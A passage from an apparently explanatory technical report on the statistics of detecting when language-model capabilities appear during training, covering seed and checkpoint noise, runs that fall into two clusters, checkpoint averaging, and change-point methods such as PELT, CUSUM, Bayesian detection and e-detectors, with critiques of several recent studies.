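Some studies average each run's last n scores before computing seed noise so that checkpoint noise doesn't inflate it. Without this step, researchers can mistake one for the other. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on average, while the standard deviation between checkpoints was 0.5. If each score came from a single checkpoint, checkpoint noise alone would typically spread three runs over about 0.8 points, so these results give no evidence of seed variation. On a grammar test in the same study, the measured effect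 of a training change ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed.

The signal-to-noise ratio, which is the spread of scores among comparable models divided by the noise between checkpoints, measures whether a test can distinguish between models. On MMLU, the spread among models comparable to OLMo 2 7B was 7.8 percent of their mean score and the checkpoint noise was 2.3 percent, for a ratio of 3.4. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the ratio was 7.5 because the noise fell to 0.6 percent. Madaan and colleagues use the same term for a model's mean score divided by the standard deviation between seeds. Their ratio is less useful because adding 50 points to every score would raise it without making the test any better at telling models apart.

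To see whether the measures agree, Heineman and colleagues trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different initial parameters and ten with different data orders. Across tests, checkpoint noise late in a run correlated closely with seed noise (R² = 0.82) and data-order noise (R² = 0.86). They therefore recommend measuring checkpoint noise as a substitute for training more runs, since it takes less compute.

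The substitute works less well for monitoring, because the score may still be climbing near a threshold, whereas late in training it has usually flattened out. In the invented run with 12 checkpoints, the last five scores are 47, 55, 66, 68 and 67. Their standard deviation is 9.2 points, but most of that comes from the upward trend. One remedy is to compare each score with the average of its two neighbors. Twice that difference is U(t−1) − 2U(t) + U(t+1), which has variance 6σ² if the trend is roughly straight over three checkpoints and the noise is independent with standard deviation σ. Across the whole run, this method estimates σ at about 3.4 points. That figure includes test error, and bends in the curve raise it a little.

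The estimate also needs many checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues took random subsets of 30 checkpoints from one run and recommend using 20 to estimate the noise within 20 percent of its true value. This is optimistic, because each subset of 20 contains two thirds of the checkpoints it is compared against. If the noise is independent and normal, an estimate from 20 checkpoints falls within 20 percent of the true value only about 78 percent of the time, and raising that to 95 percent takes about 50 checkpoints.

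### Runs that fall into two clusters

A standard deviation has been a reasonable summary of the differences between runs so far, but it works badly if some runs learn a skill and others don't. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that this split is common for abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow.

They first trained small models on two artificial tasks, with 250 seeds per model size for counting and 200 for addition. They trained the counting models on problems up to length 30 and tested them at length 60. For addition, the training problems went up to length 35 and the test was at length 40. At the smallest sizes, every run failed the longer problems. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, with few in between.

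As the addition models grew, the most common score jumped at a certain size. The average score rose much more gradually, as did the share of runs above 20 percent accuracy and the average score of those runs. The exception was between two and three layers, where the successful group appeared abruptly. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the point where models reach the minimum capacity the task requires. It took larger models for most runs to succeed, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

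On the counting task, the average score first fell and then rose as the models became wider, because a run's chance of success followed the same pattern. The average score among successful runs improved throughout.

To test the idea on real language models, they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models with random values, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 random replacements for each mixture. (For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the paper's appendix gives 20.) When 5 percent of the data was MMLU, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero because they didn't give valid multiple-choice answers. At 10 percent, they formed two clusters, one near zero and one at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 scored around or above that level. The 1.5-billion-parameter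 models reliably did so with 10 percent MMLU data.

The clusters could have been an artifact of all-or-nothing scoring, so Zhao and colleagues checked continuous metrics. They used the largest loss on any answer token for addition and the loss on the correct answer for MMLU, and both still showed clusters. They then applied Hartigan's dip test to the MMLU losses at 10 percent. The test measures the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and that of the best-fitting single-peaked distribution. A single-peaked distribution would produce a gap this large by chance less than 0.1 percent of the time. The ordinary training loss of the same models had only one peak, so the split was specific to the task.

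They found a similar split in 80 small models that learned to turn English statements into questions. Some runs learned the correct grammatical rule, and others learned to move the first auxiliary verb, which fits the training examples but fails on new sentence types.

This is strong evidence that two clusters can occur under a continuous metric, but weaker evidence about how often they occur in large pretraining runs. Replacing the top layers of a finished model differs from starting with a new seed, and the main split in the MMLU experiment was between models that could follow the answer format and models that couldn't.

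### How a gradual change produces a jump

Suppose a run scores 90 percent if it has learned a skill and 5 percent if it hasn't. The chance of learning the skill rises gradually with model size. A researcher trains one model at each of five sizes.

| Model size | Chance of learning the skill | Average score over many runs | Chance that the researcher's first success is here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 10% |
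| 2 | 30% | 31% | 27% |
| 3 | 60% | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 80% | 73% | 20% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 5% |

The average score climbs steadily with model size, but the researcher's curve contains only 5s and 90s, so it will almost certainly jump somewhere, most likely at size 3. Another researcher may see the jump at size 2 or 4. The curve can also drop from 90 to 5 as size increases, because each size is a new random draw. Zhao and colleagues could pick one seed from their counting experiment whose scores jumped with model size and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line.

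The same reasoning applies to training time. If F(t) is the share of runs that have learned the skill by step t, the average score over runs is 5 + 85F(t). This average can rise smoothly over tens of thousands of steps even if the score in every run jumps between two neighboring checkpoints. A team that uses the average curve to plan its monitoring will expect far more warning than it will get from any single run.

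### Onset dates that vary at random

Baherwani and colleagues measured how much the time of onset varies between runs, using the ten Pythia seeds at each of the five sizes. In one task, the model saw a sequence of numbers, then the same sequence again without its last number, and had to supply that number. Models of the same size learned the task at widely different training steps. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. In a single run, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then rose abruptly between two checkpoints, so the jump wasn't an artifact of scoring by accuracy.

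They traced the jump to attention heads, the components that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. They took the last checkpoint before the onset and the first one after it. They then ran the earlier model with one head's attention pattern replaced by the pattern from the same head in the later model, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. They repeated this for each head and selected the 16 with the largest effect. Replacing all 16 patterns together recovered most of the improvement. The rest of the earlier model could evidently already use the information once these heads attended to the right tokens.

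The test is good evidence about the mechanism on these examples, though the researchers used the same question to choose the heads and to measure their effect. It can't give advance warning of a capability, because it needs a checkpoint from after the capability appears. The models also had fewer than 1 billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so the results may not apply to abilities like strategic reasoning.

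### Why three seeds can mislead

Many studies train three seeds and report a mean and a standard deviation. Return to the skill that gives scores of 5 or 90, and suppose the chance of learning it is 50 percent. The true mean over runs is 47.5 and the true standard deviation is 42.5, but three seeds will give one of these results:

| Runs that learn the skill | Probability | Mean | Standard deviation |
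|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 12.5% | 5 | 0 |
| 1 of 3 | 37.5% | 33 | 49 |
| 2 of 3 | 37.5% | 62 | 49 |
| 3 of 3 | 12.5% | 90 | 0 |

In a quarter of cases, all three runs agree and the recipe looks perfectly reproducible. In the rest, the mean is a score that no run gets. For a mean of 33, the usual 95 percent interval based on the t distribution extends from −89 to 155. If the threshold is 50, a mean of 33 also makes the recipe look safe, although one of the three runs is far above the threshold.

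If three training runs all fail to learn a skill, the chance that another run learns it could still be as high as 63 percent (the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence bound). If the chance is 20 percent, a team needs 14 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports eight reinforcement learning runs that started from the same checkpoint and received random rewards, unrelated to whether the answers were correct. Accuracy rose by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5 percent to about 40 percent. But four of the runs reached between 59 and 77.5 percent, which means the other four averaged between 8 and 17 percent, so the overall average doesn't describe either group.

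A team should therefore publish the score of every run. If the scores form clusters, it should also report each cluster's average score and its share of the runs, with a confidence interval for the share.

### What one large run can establish

Developers can rarely afford to repeat their largest runs. With the intervals and repeated tests already described, they can still decide whether a single run has crossed the threshold. A single run also gives an estimate of checkpoint noise, which can suggest which tests would vary most between seeds. But the correlation that Heineman and colleagues found concerns final scores in 1-billion-parameter models and doesn't give the spread of onset dates. Checkpoint noise also can't reveal a second cluster of runs, because the checkpoints all come from one run, which falls in only one cluster.

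One earlier run is a poor guide to when the next run will cross the threshold. If two runs share a recipe and differ only in their seeds, the second is as likely to cross before the first as after it. With n earlier runs, the chance that the next one crosses before all of them is 1/(n + 1), whatever the distribution, provided that ties are rare. So a team that begins close monitoring at the earliest onset it has seen will start too late half the time after one run and 9 percent of the time after ten. It needs 19 earlier runs to reduce this to 5 percent. These figures assume that the runs share a recipe, so they don't apply if the model size or the data changes.

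The same problem affects attempts to delay a capability. Suppose the step at which a capability appears has a standard deviation of 3,000 steps between seeds. The difference between one ordinary run and one altered run has a standard deviation of about 4,200 steps, so an apparent delay has to exceed roughly 8,300 steps before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With five runs of each kind, the average delay has to exceed about 3,700 steps. Baherwani and colleagues found that two in-context abilities tended to appear earlier when models were trained on artificial data before ordinary pretraining, but they warn that four seeds are too few for firm conclusions.

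A team can get extra runs by training smaller models, which can show whether a test tends to produce clusters. The spread in their onset dates may not carry over to larger models, as the largest PolyPythias models show. A team can also save computing power by starting several runs from a late checkpoint with different data orders. This measures only the variation that arises after that checkpoint, because the runs share all their earlier training.

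### Averaging neighboring checkpoints

Averaging the scores of the last m checkpoints reduces checkpoint noise and prediction noise. If the noise is independent across checkpoints, its standard deviation falls by a factor of √m. However, the average lags behind a rising score. If the true score rises in a straight line, the lag is (m − 1)/2 checkpoints.

Suppose the noise at each checkpoint has a standard deviation of 3 points and the score rises by 2 points per checkpoint. For the third column, also suppose that neighboring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step.

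| Checkpoints averaged | Noise if independent (points) | Noise if correlated (points) | Average lags the true score by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1 point |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2 points |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4 points |
| 9 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 8 points |

At this rate of increase, averaging two checkpoints gives the smallest typical error if the noise is independent. If the score rose by only half a point per checkpoint, averaging five would be better. In the invented run, the first score above 50 comes at step 70,000, but the three-checkpoint average first reaches 50 at step 90,000 and the five-checkpoint average at step 100,000. After the run, a team can date the onset by averaging the checkpoints on both sides of each point, which removes the lag when the rise is steady. Neither kind of average reduces question noise.

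The measured benefits of averaging checkpoints are moderate. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two training datasets would work better for a larger model. Averaging late checkpoints raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9 to 71.3 percent on a combined score for 30 tasks. It also reduced the error in predicting a 13-billion-parameter model's score from small models on 20 of the 30 tasks. These experiments concern final scores and rankings, where the lag from averaging does little harm, so they can't show that averaging helps detect a capability as it appears during training.

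Nishida and colleagues averaged the parameters of up to 20 neighboring checkpoints instead of averaging their scores. For their largest model, this reduced the standard deviation of the overall score from 0.6 points to between 0.4 and 0.5 at the window sizes where the gains are readable in their results. If the fluctuations were independent between checkpoints, averaging only five would have reduced it to below 0.3, so some of the movement probably lasts for several checkpoints.

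Averaging the parameters also creates a new model. Its mean score was slightly higher than that of the individual checkpoints (48.3 percent compared with 47.7), so it could cross a nearby threshold when none of the originals do. If the threshold is meant to cover any model someone could build from the saved files, the team should test the averaged model separately and not use its score as an estimate for the latest checkpoint.

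## Detecting a change across a series of checkpoints

One score often leaves it unclear whether a model has passed a threshold, but a series of scores provides more evidence. Statisticians call a time at which the distribution of a series changes a change-point. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes offline methods, which search for change-points in a finished series, from sequential methods, which test for them as the data arrive. After a training run, a team can date a change using scores from before and after it. During the run, the team has only the scores so far and must decide at each checkpoint whether to report a change or wait for more evidence.

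### Dividing a finished run into segments

The usual offline approach divides the series into segments and treats the score as constant within each one. With m changes there are m + 1 segments, and the best division is the one that minimizes

Σ C(segment) + βm

Here C measures how badly a constant fits a segment, and β is a penalty for each change. To find changes in the average score, C can be the sum of squared deviations from the segment's average. Without the penalty, the best division would give every checkpoint its own segment, since a constant fits a single score perfectly.

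The answer depends heavily on the penalty. For the invented run with 12 checkpoints, the best divisions are:

| Penalty per change (squared points) | Changes | Location (thousands of steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 4 | 40–50, 50–60, 60–70, 90–100 |
| 200 | 2 | 50–60, 90–100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50–60 |
| 6,000 | 0 | none |

*Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley, 2011) describes two standard penalties. The Akaike criterion sets β = 2p and the Bayesian information criterion sets β = p log n, where p is the number of parameters each change adds to the model and n is the number of points in the series. Both assume that the cost is twice the negative log-likelihood. For normal noise with a known standard deviation σ, that is the squared deviation divided by σ², plus a constant, so a penalty in squared points is β multiplied by σ². Each change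 here adds an average and a date, so p = 2. With the earlier noise estimate of 3.4 points, the Bayesian penalty is 2 × log 12 × 3.4², or 57 squared points, and the method finds four changes. If the noise were 5 points, the penalty would be 124 and the method would find only two.

A minimum segment length, which prevents a single outlier from becoming a segment, also affects the result. With the penalty at 57, requiring at least two checkpoints per segment reduces the four changes to three, and requiring three reduces them to two. The first change then moves from the interval between steps 40,000 and 50,000 to the one between 50,000 and 60,000. A team should therefore choose the penalty and the minimum length before the run, and report how the dates move under other reasonable choices.

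Killick and colleagues' algorithm, PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), finds the best division without trying them all. Let F(s) be the lowest penalized cost for the first s scores. If the last change comes right after score t, the best division of the scores up to t doesn't depend on what follows, so

F(s) = min over t < s of [F(t) + C(scores t + 1 to s) + β]

starting from F(0) = −β. The algorithm computes F(1), F(2) and so on, and saves time by discarding any t that can never again be the best place for the last change. For squared deviations, it can discard t once F(t) + C(scores t + 1 to s) is at least F(s). An older method, binary segmentation, finds the best single split, then splits each part again. It is fast but can miss the best overall division. On hourly wave heights from the North Atlantic, Killick and colleagues found 17 changes with PELT and 6 with binary segmentation, which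 missed every change between 2008 and 2012.

"Optimal Detection of Changepoints with a Linear Computational Cost" tested PELT on simulated series of 100 to 50,000 points, where its speed is valuable. A training run with 154 checkpoints has only 11,935 possible segments, so a computer can evaluate them all almost instantly. For checkpoint data, PELT's advantage over binary segmentation is that it finds the exact minimum, but this doesn't show whether the penalty or the assumption of constant segments was right.

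The method finds four changes in the invented run because that second assumption is wrong there. The score rises over several checkpoints, and the method approximates the slope with a staircase. Connected straight lines fit such a curve better. Three lines, with knots at about 43,000 and 64,000 steps, leave a squared error of 88, compared with 261 for the best three constant segments, using one more parameter. But only two checkpoints fall on the middle line, so it fits them perfectly whatever their scores, and an error in either score moves the estimated onset. The standard PELT recursion also doesn't apply to connected lines, because each segment has to start where the previous one ended.

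### CUSUM, from the likelihood ratio to an alarm

For live monitoring, the classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Suppose scores follow a distribution f₀ before the change and f₁ after it. The log-likelihood ratio of a score x is

ℓ(x) = log[f₁(x) / f₀(x)]

It is positive if the score is more likely under f₁ and negative if it is more likely under f₀. Suppose both distributions are normal with standard deviation σ, and the mean moves from μ₀ to μ₁. Then the ratio simplifies to

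ℓ(x) = [(μ₁ − μ₀)/σ²] × [x − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2]

so a score counts as evidence for the change only if it is above the midpoint of the two means.

Let Sₙ be the sum of the first n log-likelihood ratios. It tends to fall before the change and rise after it, so its lowest point is a natural estimate of when the change happened. CUSUM measures how far the sum has climbed above that lowest point:

Wₙ = Sₙ − min(S₀, …, Sₙ) = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), with W₀ = 0

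It raises the alarm when Wₙ reaches a limit b. Resetting Wₙ to zero prevents a long stretch of low scores from building up a deficit that later evidence would have to offset.

For example, suppose a model's true score is 40 percent for four checkpoints and 50 percent for the next four. A test of 100 new questions at each checkpoint gives a standard error of about 5 points, so ℓ(x) = 0.4(x − 45). With the limit at log 100, or 4.6, the calculation runs as follows (the last column comes from a Bayesian method explained below):

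| Checkpoint | Score (%) | ℓ | CUSUM (W) | Probability of a change so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | −1.6 | 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 36 | −3.6 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 47 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 11% |
| 4 | 38 | −2.8 | 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 48 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 18% |
| 6 | 51 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 75% |
| 7 | 46 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 83% |
| 8 | 50 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 97% |

CUSUM raises the alarm at checkpoint 8. A rule based only on the current score, with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm at each checkpoint, would require a score of 51.6, which none of these checkpoints reached. Such rules are called Shewhart charts, and the first-crossing definition of onset is one. They are best for catching a change at the first observation after it happens, but they don't use earlier scores. CUSUM's advantage over them is largest when the change is small compared with the noise.

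This example detects a change from 40 to 50, but a model can change without crossing a threshold. One that jumps from 20 to 35 percent is still well below a threshold of 50. To monitor the threshold itself, a team can center μ₀ and μ₁ on it, for instance at 45 and 55. In the invented run, still assuming 5 points of noise, W stays at zero until step 70,000, where the score of 52 raises it to 0.8. The next score, 47, resets it to zero, the 55 after that raises it to 2.0, and the 66 at step 100,000 sets off the alarm. A team using the rule of two scores in a row above 50 would also learn of the crossing at step 100,000.

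### Average run length and Lorden's bound

The average run length to false alarm is the average number of observations before the alarm sounds if no change ever happens. Setting the limit b to the logarithm of a desired run length guarantees an average at least that long, so the limit of 4.6 guarantees an average of at least 100 checkpoints. This guarantee is conservative. By a standard approximation, the average in the example is closer to 500, and a limit of about 3 would give 100. With that lower limit, the alarm would have come at checkpoint 6, so setting the limit by simulation is worthwhile.

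The time to a false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed. If the average is 100 checkpoints, the chance of a false alarm is about 11 percent in a run of 12 checkpoints and 63 percent in a run of 100. To keep the risk over a whole run near 5 percent, the average has to be about 20 times the number of checkpoints in the run.

In 1971 Gary Lorden developed what *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, calls the first minimax theory of change detection, meaning one that judges a method by its worst case. He considered the average delay for the worst possible time of change and the worst possible scores before it. Among all methods with the same average run length to false alarm, the shortest achievable delay is approximately

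delay ≈ log(average run length) / D

where D is the average of ℓ after the change. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average information per observation that favors f₁ over f₀. Lorden proved that CUSUM approaches this bound as the run length increases, and others later showed that a slight modification is exactly optimal under his criterion.

For normal scores, D = (μ₁ − μ₀)²/2σ². In the example, D is 2 and the delay is log(100)/2, or about 2.3 checkpoints. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only log(10)/2, or 1.2 checkpoints. Noise increases the delay much more, since using a quarter as many questions doubles σ and quadruples the delay. The bound is an approximation for long run lengths, so with delays of two or three checkpoints it is better for comparing designs than for predicting the exact delay.

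CUSUM can find changes too small to see on a plot. Xie and colleagues simulated a series whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after observation 500. With a limit of 2, CUSUM detected the rise 60 observations after it began. With a limit of 1, it raised a false alarm at observation 112. The detection after 60 observations was lucky, since the average delay for such a small change is more than 200 observations, longer than most series of checkpoints.

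The team also has to choose μ₁, although it can't know in advance how high the score will go. It can use the generalized likelihood ratio, which is computed with whichever possible new level fits the scores best, or it can average the likelihood ratio over several levels. Both methods take more computation than ordinary CUSUM because they look back over earlier scores, but the extra computation is trivial for a few hundred checkpoints.

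### What a prior adds

CUSUM assumes nothing about when the change is likely to happen. A Bayesian method starts with a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the date of the change, and updates it with each score. The simplest version, by Albert Shiryaev, assumes that a change which hasn't happened yet has a fixed probability ρ of happening at the next checkpoint. If the odds of a change so far are o, the odds after the next score are

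o′ = [(o + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] × e^ℓ

The last column of the table above uses ρ = 5 percent. A team that raises the alarm at a probability of 95 percent would do so at checkpoint 8. With ρ = 20 percent, it would raise the alarm at checkpoint 7, and with ρ = 1 percent, the probability would be only 87 percent at checkpoint 8. If the prior is correct, this method has the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm.

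*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) allows several changes and doesn't require the levels before and after to be known. The method tracks the run length, which is the time since the last change. When a new score arrives, it computes how likely that score is under each possible run length, given only the scores since that change. The run length then drops to zero with a probability called the hazard, or otherwise grows by one. Normalizing the results gives a probability for each possible date of the last change.

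With a constant hazard of 1/λ, the expected time between changes is λ observations. According to *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022), a smaller λ makes the method more sensitive. Adams and MacKay used λ = 250 for stock returns and for 4,050 measurements from a well, and λ = 1,000 for weekly data on coal mine disasters. These values imply that a training run of 12 checkpoints would almost never contain a change, so a team can't simply copy them.

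The prior is most useful when earlier runs suggest when the capability will appear. If it appeared around step 60,000 in several runs of the same recipe, the team can raise the hazard near that step, so that weaker evidence sets off the alarm there. But the timing can vary widely between seeds, so a narrow prior based on one or two runs would be overconfident. The prior should also leave some probability that the capability never appears. In a 12-checkpoint run, ρ = 5 percent implies a 46 percent chance of a change by the end. The team should be willing to defend that figure before it sees any scores.

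### Why repeated looks mislead

Suppose a team tests whether the score is above 50 percent at each of 20 checkpoints and accepts a 5 percent chance of a false positive each time. If the true score stays at exactly 50 and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If a capability has not changed and each of 100 checkpoints is tested independently at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is more than 99 percent. The same problem occurs within one checkpoint if testers keep adding questions and stop as soon as the result looks significant. The increase is smaller in that case because successive results share most of their data, but checking 20 times at even intervals still raises the false positive rate from 5 percent to about 25 percent.

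The simplest way to limit false positives across repeated tests is to divide the allowed error by the number of tests. With 20 tests at 0.25 percent each, the total chance of a false positive is at most 5 percent, even if the tests are correlated. With a standard error of 5 points, a score then has to be 14 points above the threshold, instead of the 8 required for a single test at 5 percent. The team also has to fix the number of tests in advance, or give later tests smaller shares of the error so that some always remains.

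### Evidence that stays valid at every look

E-values let testers check the results as often as they like. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. It is like the money left from a one-dollar bet against the hypothesis. An e-process tracks that money over a series of bets, and if the hypothesis is true, its average is at most 1 whenever the tester decides to stop. The chance that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, so a tester who rejects the hypothesis when the process reaches 20 has at most a 5 percent risk of rejecting a true hypothesis, over all looks combined.

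For example, to test the hypothesis that the true score is at most 50 percent, testers can bet that it is 60 percent. Each correct answer multiplies the money by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the true score is 50 percent, the average multiplier is exactly 1. After 60 correct answers out of 100, the dollar has become about $7.50, which is less than the $20 needed to reject the hypothesis. If 60 percent of the answers continue to be correct, it reaches $20 after about 150 questions. A conventional one-sided test with a fixed size would need only about 70 questions for the same score, but its 5 percent error rate holds only if the testers check the results once.

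A confidence sequence is the corresponding series of intervals. Each interval contains the possible true scores that the tester hasn't yet rejected in this way, and with 95 percent probability every interval in the series contains the true score. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) built such sequences for scoring a new model on a fixed set of questions, using earlier models' records to predict which questions the new model would get right. They also tested rules for choosing the most informative next question, but on some datasets choosing uniformly at random worked better.

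*CELEUS* (2026) combines confidence sequences with a cheaper model's guesses about unmarked answers, and corrects those guesses so that they can't bias the result. It reached a target precision with 54 to 62 percent fewer marked answers than competing methods. The paper treats the gap between the question pool and the wider population separately, by widening the interval by

√(log(2/α₂)/2N)

where N is the size of the pool and α₂ is the share of the error allowed for this step. With α₂ = 2.5 percent, this adds 4.7 points on each side for a pool of 1,000 questions and 14.8 points for a pool of 100. This is a cautious allowance for question noise, and marking more answers from the same pool can't reduce it.

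Both methods evaluate one fixed model. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to a series of checkpoints, in which a program improves itself in rounds. In each round, the program proposes edited versions of itself, tests them on a fixed set of tasks, and keeps at most one. The paper's method, BranchCert, decides whether any candidate is good enough before it has run every candidate on every task. It gives each round its own error allowance, and as long as the allowances add up to α, the chance of making at least one wrong decision across all rounds is at most α. It also uses results from earlier rounds to predict later ones. A bad prediction makes the test slower but doesn't affect the guarantee.

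BranchCert decided every round correctly in six recorded loops in which a model with 9 billion parameters rewrote its own system prompt. It read an average of 19.4 percent of the scores before deciding. Its guarantee covers only accuracy on the benchmark, so it wouldn't show that a checkpoint had passed the threshold on new questions.

The same design would suit a training run. A team planning 20 checkpoints could give each a 0.25 percent error allowance and stop testing a checkpoint once its confidence sequence excludes the threshold. With the best possible bet, ruling out a score of 50 percent takes about 30 questions if the true score is 20 percent and about 1,200 if it is 45 percent. The team would therefore use most of its questions on the checkpoints near the threshold.

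Testing each checkpoint separately doesn't accumulate weak evidence across checkpoints as CUSUM does. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, combine the two ideas. An e-detector is a nonnegative process M such that, if no change happens,

E[M at time τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping rule τ. If the alarm sounds when M reaches 1/α, then M is at least 1/α at the alarm, so the average time to a false alarm must also be at least 1/α.

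Such a detector starts a new e-process at every checkpoint, as if the change were happening there, and adds them up. In the example with eight checkpoints, likelihood ratios can serve as the e-processes. The sum is 4 at checkpoint 5, 55 at checkpoint 6, 83 at checkpoint 7 and 624 at checkpoint 8, so a detector with a limit of 100 also raises the alarm at checkpoint 8. With likelihood ratios, this detector is the same as the classical Shiryaev–Roberts method.

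E-detectors are useful because they don't require exact distributions. Shin and colleagues applied one to the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that the average margin was at most −1 before the change, and that no margin exceeded 80 points. With a limit of 1,000, the detector raised the alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. For checkpoints, one could assume that the true score is at most 45 percent before the change, without specifying how it moves below that level. An average of several e-detectors is still an e-detector, which helps when the new level is unknown. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes how to combine enough of them to cover the possible levels.

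### Change-point studies of language models

Researchers have begun to apply change-point methods to checkpoints, but two recent studies show how much the results can depend on the method. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained one of Meta's OPT models on 100 million words. They tested its grammar at unevenly spaced checkpoints up to step 30,800, using 67 categories with 1,000 sentence pairs each. For each category, they tracked the difference in perplexity between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In 24 categories, the model preferred the ungrammatical sentences both early and late in training.

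They dated the separation in each category with two methods. They call one of them CUSUM, but it isn't Page's procedure. It looks back over the finished run and picks the checkpoint t with the largest difference between the average before and the average after. The other method uses a software library called ruptures to find the best segmentation. Both look for changes in the same curves, but the dates often disagree widely:

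| Category or group | "CUSUM" date (step) | Segmentation date (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions out of embedded clauses (wh-islands) | 350 | 9,750 |
| Causative verbs | 30,000 | 8,200 |
| Average, correct from early on (34 categories) | 7,351 | 6,234 |
| Average, correct only later (9 categories) | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Average, wrong throughout (24 categories) | 5,542 | 6,798 |

The largest plain difference between the average scores before and after a candidate date tends to fall near an end of the run, because averages of only a few scores are noisier. If a series of 40 scores contains only noise with standard deviation σ, the difference between the averages of the first 2 scores and the other 38 has a standard deviation of 0.73σ, compared with 0.32σ for the two halves. Multiplying each difference by √(t(T − t)/T), where T is the number of checkpoints and t is the number before the candidate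 date, corrects this and gives the same date as least-squares segmentation with one change. Roughly a quarter of the 67 "CUSUM" dates are at step 350, the second checkpoint.

The segmentation dates have a different problem. All 67 fall on five steps, from 3,450 to 9,750. This may be because the library checks only every fifth data point as a possible change by default.

Manna and colleagues conclude that a critical phase of learning ends around steps 5,000 to 7,000. The average segmentation dates fit that period, but the match could be an artifact of a coarse search grid. They chose CUSUM as their main method because it separated the groups more clearly. But they had defined the groups by the early and late averages of the same curves, and CUSUM also compares averages, so it was bound to give late dates to a group whose preference reverses late. The finding that the model prefers some ungrammatical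 sentences throughout training doesn't depend on the dates and is much better supported.

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, used PELT on 19 public checkpoints of two Pythia models, spaced mostly by powers of 2 from step 0 to step 143,000. The series was an index of how abruptly linguistic information becomes readable from one layer of the model to the next, not a capability score. With a minimum segment of three checkpoints, PELT found a change at step 256 in the 410-million-parameter model. The index averaged 39.6 before the change and 66.0 after.

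One value accounts for nearly all of this increase. At step 1,000 the index was close to 300, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed, which Rahbar describes as probably an artifact of the fit. If the later segment has ten checkpoints, removing this spike lowers its average from 66 to about 40, the same as before the change. The minimum length kept PELT from making the spike its own segment, but the spike still distorted a longer one. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the index was between 100 and 291 from step 128 to step 1,000 and close to zero from step 4,000 on, yet PELT found no change. PELT doesn't test for statistical significance, so whether it finds a change in such a noisy series depends on the cost function and the penalty.

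These studies are weak evidence about when the models changed, because neither repeated the analysis with other training seeds to check whether the dates were stable.

### Where training data breaks the assumptions

Standard change detection assumes many independent observations whose level stays constant, then suddenly shifts to a new one. Training runs differ from this model in several ways, some more serious than others.

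**Few checkpoints, unevenly spaced.** The methods measure delay in checkpoints, not training steps. In the invented run, a delay of three checkpoints is 30,000 steps. With 31 logarithmically spaced checkpoints between steps 100 and 100,000, the same delay after a change just before step 50,000 would put the alarm at the end of the run. A team using a Bayesian method should set a larger hazard for longer gaps, since more can happen in 20,000 steps than in 26. A team using any live method can save extra checkpoints near the expected crossing and test them as soon as the evidence starts to rise.

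Reusing the same questions at every checkpoint is the most serious problem for a threshold alarm. In the CUSUM example, each checkpoint answered new questions. If a team instead reuses one set of 100 questions, question noise shifts every score by the same amount, typically about 3.5 points if it makes up half the variance. For a model with a true score of 40, W should change by an average of −2 per checkpoint before the reset to zero. If the set is 3.5 points too easy, the average is −0.6. If it is 7 points too easy, the average is +0.8, and W will climb until it sets off a false alarm, even though the model hasn't changed.

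E-detectors don't solve the problem of reusing the same questions at every checkpoint. They allow observations to depend on each other, but each bet must be fair given the earlier scores. Once those scores suggest that the question set is easy, a bet based on the original baseline is no longer fair. The team can draw new questions from a large pool at each checkpoint, or accept that an alarm applies only to the score on this set. If it only wants to detect a change, it can compare each checkpoint with one early checkpoint, question by question. The early checkpoint's prediction noise then affects every comparison, so that checkpoint should get many attempts per question.

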